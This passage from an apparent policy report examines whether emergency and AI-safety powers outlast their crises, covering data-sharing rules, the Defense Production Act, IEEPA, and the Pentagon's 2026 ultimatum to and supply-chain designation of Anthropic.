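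Courts have declined to block the agreement but have ruled against the way the IRS carried it out. A federal judge in Washington refused to block the agreement in May 2025, and the appeal court for the District of Columbia upheld her decision on 24 February 2026. In a separate case, another Washington judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, halted the sharing in November 2025. Two days after the appeal court's ruling, she found that the IRS had broken the confidentiality law about 42,695 times by disclosing addresses when ICE's request had not properly included the taxpayer's address, as the statute requires. The government appealed against her order. A judge in Massachusetts also barred ICE from using the addresses it had already received, which was necessary because halting further disclosures does not restrict the use of data already shared.

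The tax case is a warning against relying too heavily on statutes. Taxpayers had far more than a minister's word to protect them, because the confidentiality rule was nearly fifty years old and carried criminal penalties. But their protection depended on the exception to that rule, and on whether anyone checked that each request met its conditions.

### Incident reports and test results

There is no documented case of officials misusing records that exist because of an AI safety rule. That is only mildly reassuring, because California's SB 53 and the EU's enforcement powers are less than a year old and New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. Misuse could also take months to become public, as police access to SafeWA data did when it went undisclosed for six months.

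The pandemic comparison is weakest for incident reports, because they mostly concern companies. SB 53 requires a developer to report the date of a critical safety incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies as critical, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The report need not name any users, so it would be of little use to a detective, but it might be very useful to a competitor or to an official in a dispute with the developer.

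SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law. But it lets the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, share them with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. Before sharing a report, the two offices must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The law does not specify what the recipient may do with the report. A federal agency could receive one as a warning about a dangerous model and later cite it in a contract dispute with the developer.

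New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The state's Freedom of Information Law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and records whose release could endanger someone's life or safety. Those exemptions apply to requests from the public and do not by themselves prevent one agency from sharing a report with another.

The EU's AI Act is stricter. Article 78 requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need, keep it confidential, and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. But it also preserves any duty to provide information under a member state's criminal law. European legislators deliberately and publicly left open a gap similar to the one Balakrishnan overlooked in Singapore.

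Intelligence agencies could foreseeably use the results of safety evaluations to choose models for their own operations. If a test finds that a model is unusually good at breaking into computer networks, officials learn that they should protect those networks, and an intelligence agency learns which model it might want to use. The US National Security Agency has an interest in both protecting networks and breaking into them, and its director helps choose the models for the government's voluntary review.

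### Identity records and retained conversations

Data about users is much closer to what the contact-tracing apps held. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, partly so that the government could learn when one of them was training a powerful model. Such a register could help catch someone building a cyberweapon, but it would also be useful to tax inspectors, immigration officers and anyone looking for the person behind an anonymous account. Under the Stored Communications Act, the main federal law on data held by online services, investigators can often get a customer's name, address and payment details with a subpoena that no judge has approved.

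Conversations are even more sensitive. Anthropic required 30-day retention for its model Fable 5. There is a reasonable safety case for keeping conversations for a while, because someone who wants help with a weapon can spread the work over many innocent-looking requests, and a reviewer who sees only one will miss the pattern. But the stored conversations would also include people's medical worries, business plans and confessions. Although the requirement comes from a company rather than a government, it creates records that a government can demand.

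If the police suspected a Fable 5 user of burglary, they would normally need a warrant to read the user's conversations. That is better protection than SafeWA's users had, but the crime need not be related to AI safety. The conversations can also be kept for longer than 30 days. Federal law lets investigators tell a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days while they seek a warrant, and renew the request for another 90, without asking a judge first.

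Private litigants can also delay the deletion of data. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI had told users that it would normally erase deleted chats within 30 days. The newspaper had a legitimate reason to want evidence, but OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' privacy choices. The obligation to keep saving new chats lasted until late September, so for more than four months OpenAI kept chats that users had deleted, even though those users weren't parties to the lawsuit.

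## Why do crisis powers persist and grow, and how often do they?

About a decade after London police began using a power to stop and search people without suspicion, Parliament repealed it. American police still get warrants for secret searches under a 2001 law. A few such cases can't show which outcome is normal. To judge that, we need some idea of why crisis powers would last and a count of how many do.

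### Higgs's ratchet

The most influential account is *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the economic historian Robert Higgs. He argues that government grows at a fairly steady rate in normal times, but that a war or depression makes it grow much faster. It stays large while the crisis lasts, then shrinks, but not to the size it would have reached without the crisis. This incomplete shrinking is called the ratchet effect. Normal growth then resumes from the higher level. Higgs names five stages: precrisis normality, expansion, maturity, retrenchment and post-crisis normality (as quoted by the blogger Lanke, 2014).

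US federal spending in the First World War fits this pattern. It rose from about $0.7 billion in fiscal 1916 to $18.5 billion in 1919. By the mid-1920s it had fallen to around $3 billion, still about four times the prewar level. Prices had risen by roughly 60%, and much of the remaining increase went to interest on war debt and care for veterans. The top rate of income tax rose from 15% in 1916 to 77% in 1918, then fell to 25% in 1925.

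Higgs's argument covers the government's authority as well as its spending. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 for use in war, and Franklin Roosevelt relied on it in March 1933 to close the country's banks in peacetime. Higgs also thought that crises change people's beliefs about what government is for. The Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, summarises him as arguing that a series of national crises wore down the traditional barriers to government's growth. It adds that, by conventional measures, American government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900.

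Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman had made a similar argument about Britain in 1961. They thought that the taxes voters will tolerate limit public spending in peacetime. A war raises that limit, and when it ends people have got used to paying more, so the government can afford things it previously could not. They called this the displacement effect. British public spending rose from about an eighth of national income before 1914 to about a quarter in the 1920s. The effect resembles repurposing, because taxes that voters accepted for a war end up paying for something else.

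### Does the ratchet have a mechanism?

The law professors Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, objected that nobody had explained the mechanism behind the ratchet theory, in which powers rise in an emergency but are prevented from falling afterwards. They also found the theory's assumptions about people implausible, because if emergency powers reliably became permanent, voters and legislators ought to notice and grant them less freely the next time.

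Posner and Vermeule think that long-term changes in technology and population explain the rise of executive power better than repeated emergencies do. They add that believers in the ratchet overlook trends in the other direction, such as the growth of individual rights. They also think a ratchet isn't necessarily bad, since the arrangements before a crisis may have needed to change.

Governments do give powers back. The US government had dropped most of its wartime price controls by the end of 1946. Vermeule (2008) accepts that executives usually gain authority in an emergency, but asks whether they gain more than they would be given by a rational legislature that revises its view of the risk as evidence comes in. In 2005 Tony Blair asked Parliament for the power to hold terrorism suspects for 90 days without charge. Parliament allowed 28 days, and in 2011 the limit went back to 14, where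 it had been before his request. But 14 days was double the limit in the original 2000 law, so whether this counts as a ratchet depends on whether you measure from 2000 or 2005.

In reply to Posner and Vermeule, political scientists and economists can name several plausible mechanisms that keep crisis powers in place, though each applies only to some powers.

An agency that holds a power may want to keep it. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen assumed that the heads of agencies want bigger budgets because their pay, status and influence depend on them. An agency knows what its work costs and legislators don't, so the agency can offer them a large package of work to accept or reject as a whole. Suppose the first inspection is worth $100,000 to legislators, each further one is worth $1,000 less than the one before, and every inspection costs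 $60,000. Well-informed legislators would pay for about 40, because any more would each cost more than they are worth. An agency that hides its costs can get about 80, because the total value of 80 inspections still just covers their total cost.

Niskanen's theory predicts that agencies will look for new work as the original threat fades, but not all of them do. James Q. Wilson pointed out in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement for years, partly because he feared it would corrupt his agents.

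A power can also gain supporters outside government. Companies that sell airport scanners benefit greatly from screening rules, while passengers who queue for ten minutes have little reason to organise against them. On this account, powers last when a few people gain a lot and everyone else loses a little, and are repealed when the burden falls on a rich, well-organised group.

Money already spent may also help powers persist. A database is expensive to build but costs little to search again, so a use that would never have justified building it can seem worthwhile once it exists, as it did to the Perth police. If this is why powers persist, a curfew should be easier to end than a register. Registers can still be removed, though, and Singapore deleted nearly all of its contact-tracing data.

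Court rulings can outlast the policies they upheld. Bradley (2013) describes the concern that emergency authority may create precedents that distort the law in normal times. The US Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast in *Korematsu* in 1944, and did not disown the decision until 2018. Rulings entrench emergency powers in this way only if someone sues and the government wins. When Harry Truman lost the 1952 case over his seizure of the steel mills, the ruling became a limit on later presidents.

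Fear of blame is probably the most general reason crisis powers persist. A legislator who votes to keep a useless power rarely suffers for it, but one who votes to repeal it may lose her seat if an attack follows, even if the power would not have stopped the attack. *Manufactured Emergencies*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, describes something similar in Congress. In laws passed in the 1970s, Congress gave up most of its role before a president declares an emergency in exchange for a say over whether the emergency continues. It has rarely used that say to stop a president, and the article notes that undoing emergency action was often politically harder than letting it continue. Fear of blame is likely to preserve even powers that nobody uses, especially when the feared event is rare and terrible.

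Posner and Vermeule are right that nothing guarantees a ratchet after every crisis, but they go too far if they mean that no mechanism for one exists. We need data to determine how often such mechanisms keep crisis powers in place.

### What the counts show

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have assembled the broadest evidence. They study states of emergency, formal declarations that usually let a government set aside some constitutional limits. Their book *State of Emergency* (2024) reports that at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2019.

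In the book's most relevant chapter, *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (2024), Bjørnskov and Voigt examined 850 emergencies to see how quickly countries regained their earlier institutional quality and civil liberties. A "fair share" did so very rapidly. Others took a very long time, or may never have recovered in practice. Recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power.

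These results support neither a ratchet in every country nor a general return to normal. The measures also describe a country's institutions as a whole, so a government could keep a new surveillance law while its overall score recovered, or its score could fall for an unrelated reason.

*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classed 115 of 853 declarations, about 13%, as unlawful because the government declared the emergency improperly, exceeded its emergency powers or kept the emergency going beyond the constitutional maximum. By this count, at most 13% overran the maximum, but the count leaves out emergencies that a government lawfully renews again and again. Israel has been in a declared emergency since 1948, and Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* describes how the Knesset's renewals have become routine.

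In that dataset, autocracies were more likely than democracies to break their own constitutions. But *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that during the pandemic, unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and that the risk was higher where the rule of law was better. This may be because independent courts and a free press expose illegality that would go unrecorded elsewhere.

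Two findings fit the suspicion that governments declare emergencies because they want the power for its own sake. *This time is different?* found that in the first wave of Covid-19, the main predictor of a declaration was how much discretionary power the government would gain, while the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant. *Emergencies*, an earlier study of natural disasters by Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), found more damage to basic human rights where an emergency was easier to declare. But voters seem to restrain governments somewhat. In a sample of 79 countries, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020), in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, found that governments were less likely to declare emergencies in election years, supposedly because they expected a declaration to be unpopular.

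The number of Covid-19 states of emergency fell quickly at first, then more slowly. International IDEA's *Pandemic states of emergency* (2022) counted as many as 93 in March 2020 and an average of 51 after 1 July, even though later waves brought far more cases. Many governments that kept theirs renewed them repeatedly.

Half of US states still had a COVID-19 emergency in force in late February 2022, according to Ballotpedia's *COVID-19 emergency orders still active in 25 states* (2022). They included 12 of the 14 states where Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers, but only 8 of the 23 where Republicans did. A mechanism built into all emergency powers would not produce such a gap between parties. The virus was also still killing people, so an emergency still active then may have been justified. California ended its emergency a year later.

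The timing problem is worse in *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste*, which set out to document a regulatory ratchet in the American states. It found that regulatory restrictions grew by 0.41% between 2019 and 2020 and by 0.72% between 2020 and 2021. This growth is evidence for Higgs's expansion stage, but a ratchet also requires that some of it remain after retrenchment, and 2021 was too early to tell.

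Counting declarations can also make the rollback look more complete than it was. Hungary's government declared a "state of danger" in March 2020 and lifted it in June, so a count of active emergencies would show Hungary's as over. But as *COVID-19 and shrinking civic spaces* reports, a new crime of spreading false information during an emergency stayed in the criminal code. Other legal changes let the government restrict movement and assembly in a future health crisis without parliament's approval.

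### The powers nobody remembers

Most writing on this subject starts from examples, and writers choose examples because something went wrong. *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely?*, an article on the political science site Good Authority, gives three examples of emergency laws that lingered: the American Espionage Act of 1917, British emergency rules for Northern Ireland from the early 1920s, and a British law of 1939 against the Irish Republican Army. Only the Espionage Act is still law, although the article says all three are. The 1939 law lapsed in the 1950s, and Parliament repealed the Northern Ireland rules in 1973, but later anti-terrorism laws revived many of the same powers.

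Even specialists can lose track of crisis laws that have expired. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 let officials detain people who might be infectious. That power, like most of the Act's temporary provisions, expired in England within about two years, and few people will ever cite it as a precedent. If a hundred crisis powers lapse for every ten that survive, but historians write books only about the ten, readers of those books will overestimate how often crisis powers survive.

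The cases in this report have the same bias, since courts and journalists documented them because the use was controversial. Secret powers create a bias in the other direction, because they can persist for years before anyone outside government knows enough to count them.

To calculate a fair base rate, researchers would list every power that a group of legislatures granted in a set of crises, adding each one on the day it passed. After, say, five and ten years, they would record whether each power was still law, what officials used it for and whether another statute had absorbed it, as happened in Northern Ireland. They would also need to compare these powers with those granted by ordinary laws in the same years. Legislatures seldom repeal anything, so a 70% survival rate for crisis powers would be unremarkable if 90% of ordinary powers survived. They would also have to separate powers whose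 threat had passed from those whose threat remained. Bjørnskov and Voigt's data come closest, but they cover declarations and countries rather than individual powers, so nobody can yet put a defensible percentage on the chance that a crisis power will outlast its crisis.

### An emergency without an end

Higgs's model needs a crisis that ends, so that people can see whether the government shrinks afterwards. An AI safety regulator may never reach that stage, because no event will mark the end of the danger and every new frontier model could bring new risks. During the pandemic, the O'Neill Institute's *It's time to reconsider state of emergency declarations for sustained crises* raised the related question of how to judge laws meant to be temporary once a crisis drags on.

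A power's survival is not evidence of a ratchet if the danger it was granted to address continues. If models still pose a bioweapons risk in 2040, a regulator that still tests them for it is doing what it was set up to do.

Fear of blame would give ministers a strong reason to keep an AI safety regulator's powers in place. Ten years without a catastrophe might mean that the safeguards work or that nobody needed them, and a minister who wrongly removed them could be held responsible for a catastrophe. Sunk investment could also help the powers grow, because a laboratory that can already test whether a model helps with hacking could test whether it helps with fraud or political persuasion at little extra cost.

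Niskanen's theory fits an AI regulator less well. Legislators would struggle to judge what a proper evaluation costs, so the regulator would have room to ask for more money. But it would depend for much of its information on developers, who can also hire away its best staff.

The biggest difference from counterterrorism is that AI safety powers burden the companies that build frontier models, which are few, rich and good at lobbying, whereas airline passengers and people whom the police search are numerous and mostly unorganised. Some of these companies may defend rules that burden smaller rivals, and auditors will defend the rules that require audits. Still, because the burden falls on these companies, repeal is more likely than it was for most powers created after 2001.

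The US government has already withdrawn one power granted for AI safety. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report to the government when they trained the largest AI models. Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months later. He would probably have found this harder if a model had already helped someone carry out a serious attack.

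## Which emergency and wartime laws already reach AI companies?

Biden used the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War, to impose a reporting duty on AI companies. Trump revoked that duty in January 2025 but left the Act unchanged, so a later president could use it for AI again. The Act is one of several old emergency laws that reach AI companies, although legislators wrote them with steel mills and foreign bank accounts in mind.

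### How the Defense Production Act works

The Act originally had seven parts, called titles. Congress dropped four of them in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The dropped titles included the harshest powers, to requisition property and to control wages and prices, which had lasted about three years. Congress has renewed the other three titles more than fifty times.

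Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president make a company accept a government order and fill it before its other work. If the army and a bank both want chips from the same factory, a priority order puts the army first. The president may also "allocate materials, services, and facilities", deciding who gets them and on what terms. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War, but presidents have rarely used the allocation power since.

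Title III of the Defense Production Act provides money, mainly through subsidies and promises to buy. Title VII contains several other powers, including section 705, which lets the president demand information from companies. The Commerce Department has mostly used section 705 to survey industries that the military depends on, and it surveyed AI companies as early as 1994.

The Act's powers are supposed to serve "national defense", but Congress has repeatedly widened the definition (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a 2024 memorandum for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group). The term now covers energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. Officials used the Act to order ventilators during the pandemic and to keep natural gas flowing to California during its electricity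 crisis of 2000–2001.

Presidents of both parties have used Title III for their own energy policies. Biden used it for clean energy, over the objections of some members of Congress. Trump used it for oil on 22 October 2026, less than two weeks before the midterm elections, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. He had a security argument, because fuel prices had surged since the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February. On the same day as Trump's October action, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described the latest award, for a pipeline to carry gas from Pennsylvania to New York. Because energy counts as national defense, an official who favoured political allies could probably stay within the text of the law, though Republican support for a project does not show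 that politics decided the award.

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress let it lapse in October and November 2025. Congress has since used a stopgap funding law to move the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026).

### From industrial surveys to AI reports

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general-purpose models that could threaten security. The companies had to report on their training runs, how they protected the models' weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), and the results of tests for dangerous behaviour. Until the department set its own threshold, the requirement applied to models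 trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

The order did not name the provision it relied on, but Bullock and colleagues conclude from its wording and from officials' statements that it was section 705. Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and some industry groups argued that this use stretched the Act, because the Act exists to increase production, not restrict it, and because AI was not a national emergency.

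Bullock and colleagues find both arguments weak. Section 705 does not require an emergency, and safety testing is part of making a sophisticated product. The Commerce Department used the section in 2018 to examine security spending among suppliers of a military cargo plane. They worry more about the duration of Biden's order. Earlier surveys described an industry at one moment, but the order called for reports on an "ongoing basis" with no end date. President George H. W. Bush complained in 1992 that even ordinary peacetime surveys under section 705 would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in American businesses.

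This is a fair example of mission creep, with AI safety as the new aim. A power to survey defence suppliers had become a standing duty on AI developers, most of whose customers were civilians. The duty may well have been lawful, but no court ruled on it. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order. Three days later, he told agencies to review what they had done under it and to undo whatever conflicted with his own policy.

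### The ultimatum to Anthropic

On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Officials threatened to invoke the Act if the company did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). The Pentagon had originally agreed to a contract that barred the military from using Anthropic's model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. It now wanted its AI contracts to permit "any lawful use" because it believed that the law, not a supplier, should determine what the military may do.

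Biden's order had only demanded information, while Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I of the Defense Production Act. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) called this an enormous escalation and noted that Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. The order was meant to make AI safer, but it helped the government's case for removing limits that Anthropic regarded as safety measures.

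Even if the Act covers AI, it may not authorise every demand. Much depends on whether Claude without the limits is the same product. The government could argue that it is, because only the terms of sale would change, not the model or its capabilities. The Act's regulations normally let a company refuse a buyer who will not meet its usual terms, but the Commerce Department can override that rule. The allocation power also lets the president distribute services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary.

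Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of the service, that it does not sell Claude to anyone without them, and that the Pentagon was therefore ordering a new product. Some agencies believe the Act lets them order new products, but James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, thinks Congress would have needed to say so clearly. Charlie Bullock, the lead author of the 2024 memorandum, said neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

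The government would have a harder time forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and Anthropic could argue that the order violated the First Amendment by making it express values it rejects. In a similar dispute in 2016, a magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the government get into a locked iPhone. But in that case the government relied on a general statute about court orders, while the Defense Production Act expressly lets it compel companies.

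Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said Congress had not passed the Act to give officials tools "to extort American companies" (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026)). Republicans had called Biden's much milder use of it overreach. Each party objected when the other held the power, which at least suggests that people in both parties worry about the Act's breadth.

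Lawfare reported that by Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat and turned to the supply-chain-risk designation. As a result, no court decided what Title I allows. Officials can still benefit from that uncertainty, because a company may give in rather than risk criminal penalties for disobeying an order that turns out to be valid, although Anthropic did not.

### Foreign apps and cloud customers

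The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block or prohibit transactions that involve foreign property or interests. He must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. Congress passed the act in 1977 to limit peacetime use of the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Roosevelt had used to close the banks. IEEPA would be a poor fit for a contract dispute between the Pentagon and an American company, but it could reach that company's sales to foreign customers.

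In August 2020 Trump used IEEPA against the Chinese-owned apps TikTok and WeChat, arguing that China's government could obtain Americans' data through them. But IEEPA doesn't let a president restrict, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials", and it also protects personal communications. Judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the TikTok restrictions largely because of these exemptions, while a judge in California blocked the WeChat ban because it probably violated users' free speech. Biden withdrew both orders in 2021. Congress passed a separate law in 2024 requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025.

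Nobody knows how far the exemption would protect an AI company. Bullock and colleagues say it is unsettled whether the exemption covers sending a model's weights abroad. Weights are a long list of numbers that only a computer can use, so a court might treat them as machinery. A chatbot's answers look much more like information. A developer could argue that banning foreign subscriptions indirectly restricts those answers, much as the app ban indirectly restricted TikTok's videos.

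The use of IEEPA on cloud services grew in steps. In 2015, President Obama declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks so that he could freeze attackers' assets. In January 2021, on his last full day in office, Trump used the same emergency to order identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. Biden's 2023 order added a duty to report foreign customers who train powerful models. The Commerce Department used that duty as the basis for the register of cloud customers it proposed in 2024. Each step had a plausible link to cyberattacks, since someone could train a model to carry them out. But an emergency declared to freeze attackers' assets had become a reason to monitor AI training. This caused little controversy, which Bullock and colleagues attribute partly to bipartisan agreement on keeping advanced AI from China.

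### What the tariff ruling changes

Four days before the ultimatum to Anthropic, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that IEEPA does not authorise the president to impose tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then used the statute to tax imports from nearly every country.

The government had relied on the president's power to "regulate" the "importation" of goods. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that IEEPA lists nine kinds of action, such as "investigate" and "prohibit", and that none of them is taxation. In almost fifty years, no president had read the law as allowing tariffs. Congress usually grants tariff powers explicitly and with limits. One trade law, for example, allows a temporary import surcharge of up to 15% for 150 days.

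The ruling gives AI companies only limited protection. A president can no longer use IEEPA to tax imported AI services, but he can still try to ban them, because the statute lists "prohibit" among his powers. The Court expressly declined to say what else "regulate" allows. Bullock and colleagues thought a president might be able to use IEEPA to make American developers pass a safety evaluation before selling access abroad. Such a rule would be unprecedented, which would count against it, but the statute does let a president act through licences.

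The justices also disagreed about their reasons. Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it hands over a power of great economic or political importance. He rejected an exception for emergency laws, quoting Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 remark that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Only two colleagues joined that part of his opinion, while the other three in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Rozenshtein notes that the doctrine could still help a company resist a Title I order, but adds that Congress plainly meant the Defense Production Act to let presidents direct parts of the economy.

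The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, explains that lower courts had also ruled against the tariffs but suspended their decisions during the appeals. The earliest tariffs stayed in force for about a year until the challengers won.

### Ranking the laws

Bullock and colleagues ranked existing laws by how useful and realistic they seemed for tracking and licensing frontier AI. These are the first five, with what has happened since.

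| Law | Assessment in July 2024 | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | In use for AI reports; more use reasonably likely | Trump revoked the reporting duty in January 2025; Hegseth threatened Anthropic in February 2026 |
| Export controls | In use on chips; more use likely | The Commerce Department applied them to two Anthropic models in June 2026 |
| IEEPA | In use for cloud identity checks; more use possible | The Supreme Court ruled out tariffs in February 2026 |
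| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Unlikely | No reported use against AI |
| Conditions on federal funding | Reasonably likely | The Pentagon sought "any lawful use" terms in January 2026 |

Export controls now rank first because they are the only law here that the government is known to have used to end public access to a frontier model. The Defense Production Act comes second because its limits are untested and a president can use it on purely domestic business. In 2024, nineteen months before Hegseth made his threat, the memorandum described an aggressive use of Title I as unlikely because recent administrations had been reluctant to use the Act's full scope.

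They had also imagined the government using contract conditions to make developers follow safety practices. The Pentagon used the same kind of condition to stop developers from limiting military use. It is entitled to decide what to buy, but this shows that we can't infer much about how a power will be used from the fact that it exists.

Section 606(c) would be the most drastic of these powers if it applied. It lets the president, during a war or national emergency, close or take control of devices that emit certain radio frequencies and could serve as navigational aids. Congress wrote it in 1934 with radio stations in mind, but many modern computers may technically qualify, though perhaps not servers that communicate only through optical fibre. Bullock and colleagues doubt that courts would let a president use the section to run a general AI licensing scheme, but in a real emergency a president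 might try to shut down a particular data centre and then defend the decision in court.

### Open-ended words

The two main statutes differ in how specifically they define the president's powers, which matters to anyone drafting an AI safety power. IEEPA lists the actions a president may take, so the Court could count the absence of tariffs from that list against him. Title I has no such list of the conditions he may attach when he allocates services. Baker called its language the sort that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". Legislators wanted a president to be able to respond to shortages they could not foresee, which was sensible in 1950, but the same words now support a plausible claim to authority over the terms on which a company licenses software.

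A bill in Congress would narrow Title I of the Defense Production Act by letting a president use priority orders only to deal with a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. It would also extend the Act to 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

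The new condition would rule out some uses, but a president can declare a national emergency on his own. Dozens of emergencies declared under IEEPA are still in force, the oldest from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979, and the 2015 emergency over cyberattacks shows how easily one can be extended to cover AI. If the bill had been law in February, Hegseth would have needed to connect his demand to an emergency, but he might only have had to ask the president to declare one.

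## Was the Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic a misuse of a security power?

After dropping his threat to use the Defense Production Act, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws that let the Pentagon keep risky suppliers out of its computer systems. A federal judge in California struck down one designation in August 2026, and a month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other. The rulings differed largely because of a few words in the statutes, but the judges also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted.

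### From contract to ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control.

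That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind, so a use could be legal and still dangerous.

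The Pentagon denied wanting either use. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. That left a disagreement about who should set the limits. At his meeting with Amodei that month, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but insisted that no supplier would hold a veto over the department.

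Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, the day before the deadline. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designations on 3 March.

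### "An adversary" and "any person"

The two laws define a supply-chain risk in similar but not identical words.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate |
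| Court that hears challenges | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeal court in Washington |
| Outcome | Judge Lin struck down the designation on 27 August 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it on 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic had to sue twice because the 2018 Act sends all challenges to the D.C. Circuit, as A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains.

When Congress wrote section 3252, it was worried that global supply chains would let someone slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements".

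Suppose an American company sells mapping software to the navy but objects to nuclear weapons, so it openly designs the software to reject the coordinates of missile targets. It would be odd to call the company an adversary of the United States, but it is legally a person, and a lawyer could argue that it has manipulated how its product works.

### Judge Lin's ruling

In California, the government defended calling Anthropic an "adversary" by arguing that the company's hostile statements to the press and an employee's questions about a military operation raised the risk that it would turn to sabotage and "poison" a future model. Lin replied that section 3252 covers covert acts, not a position taken openly in contract talks. Even giving the Pentagon maximum deference, she found no articulable reason to suspect that Anthropic would sabotage anything.

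The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model first. The government did not rebut this evidence. It then dropped Michael's claim and argued about future models instead.

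Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. Section 3252 requires him to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work, but his letters did neither. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead. She also held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond before the designation. A response might have mattered, because Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about access to installed models.

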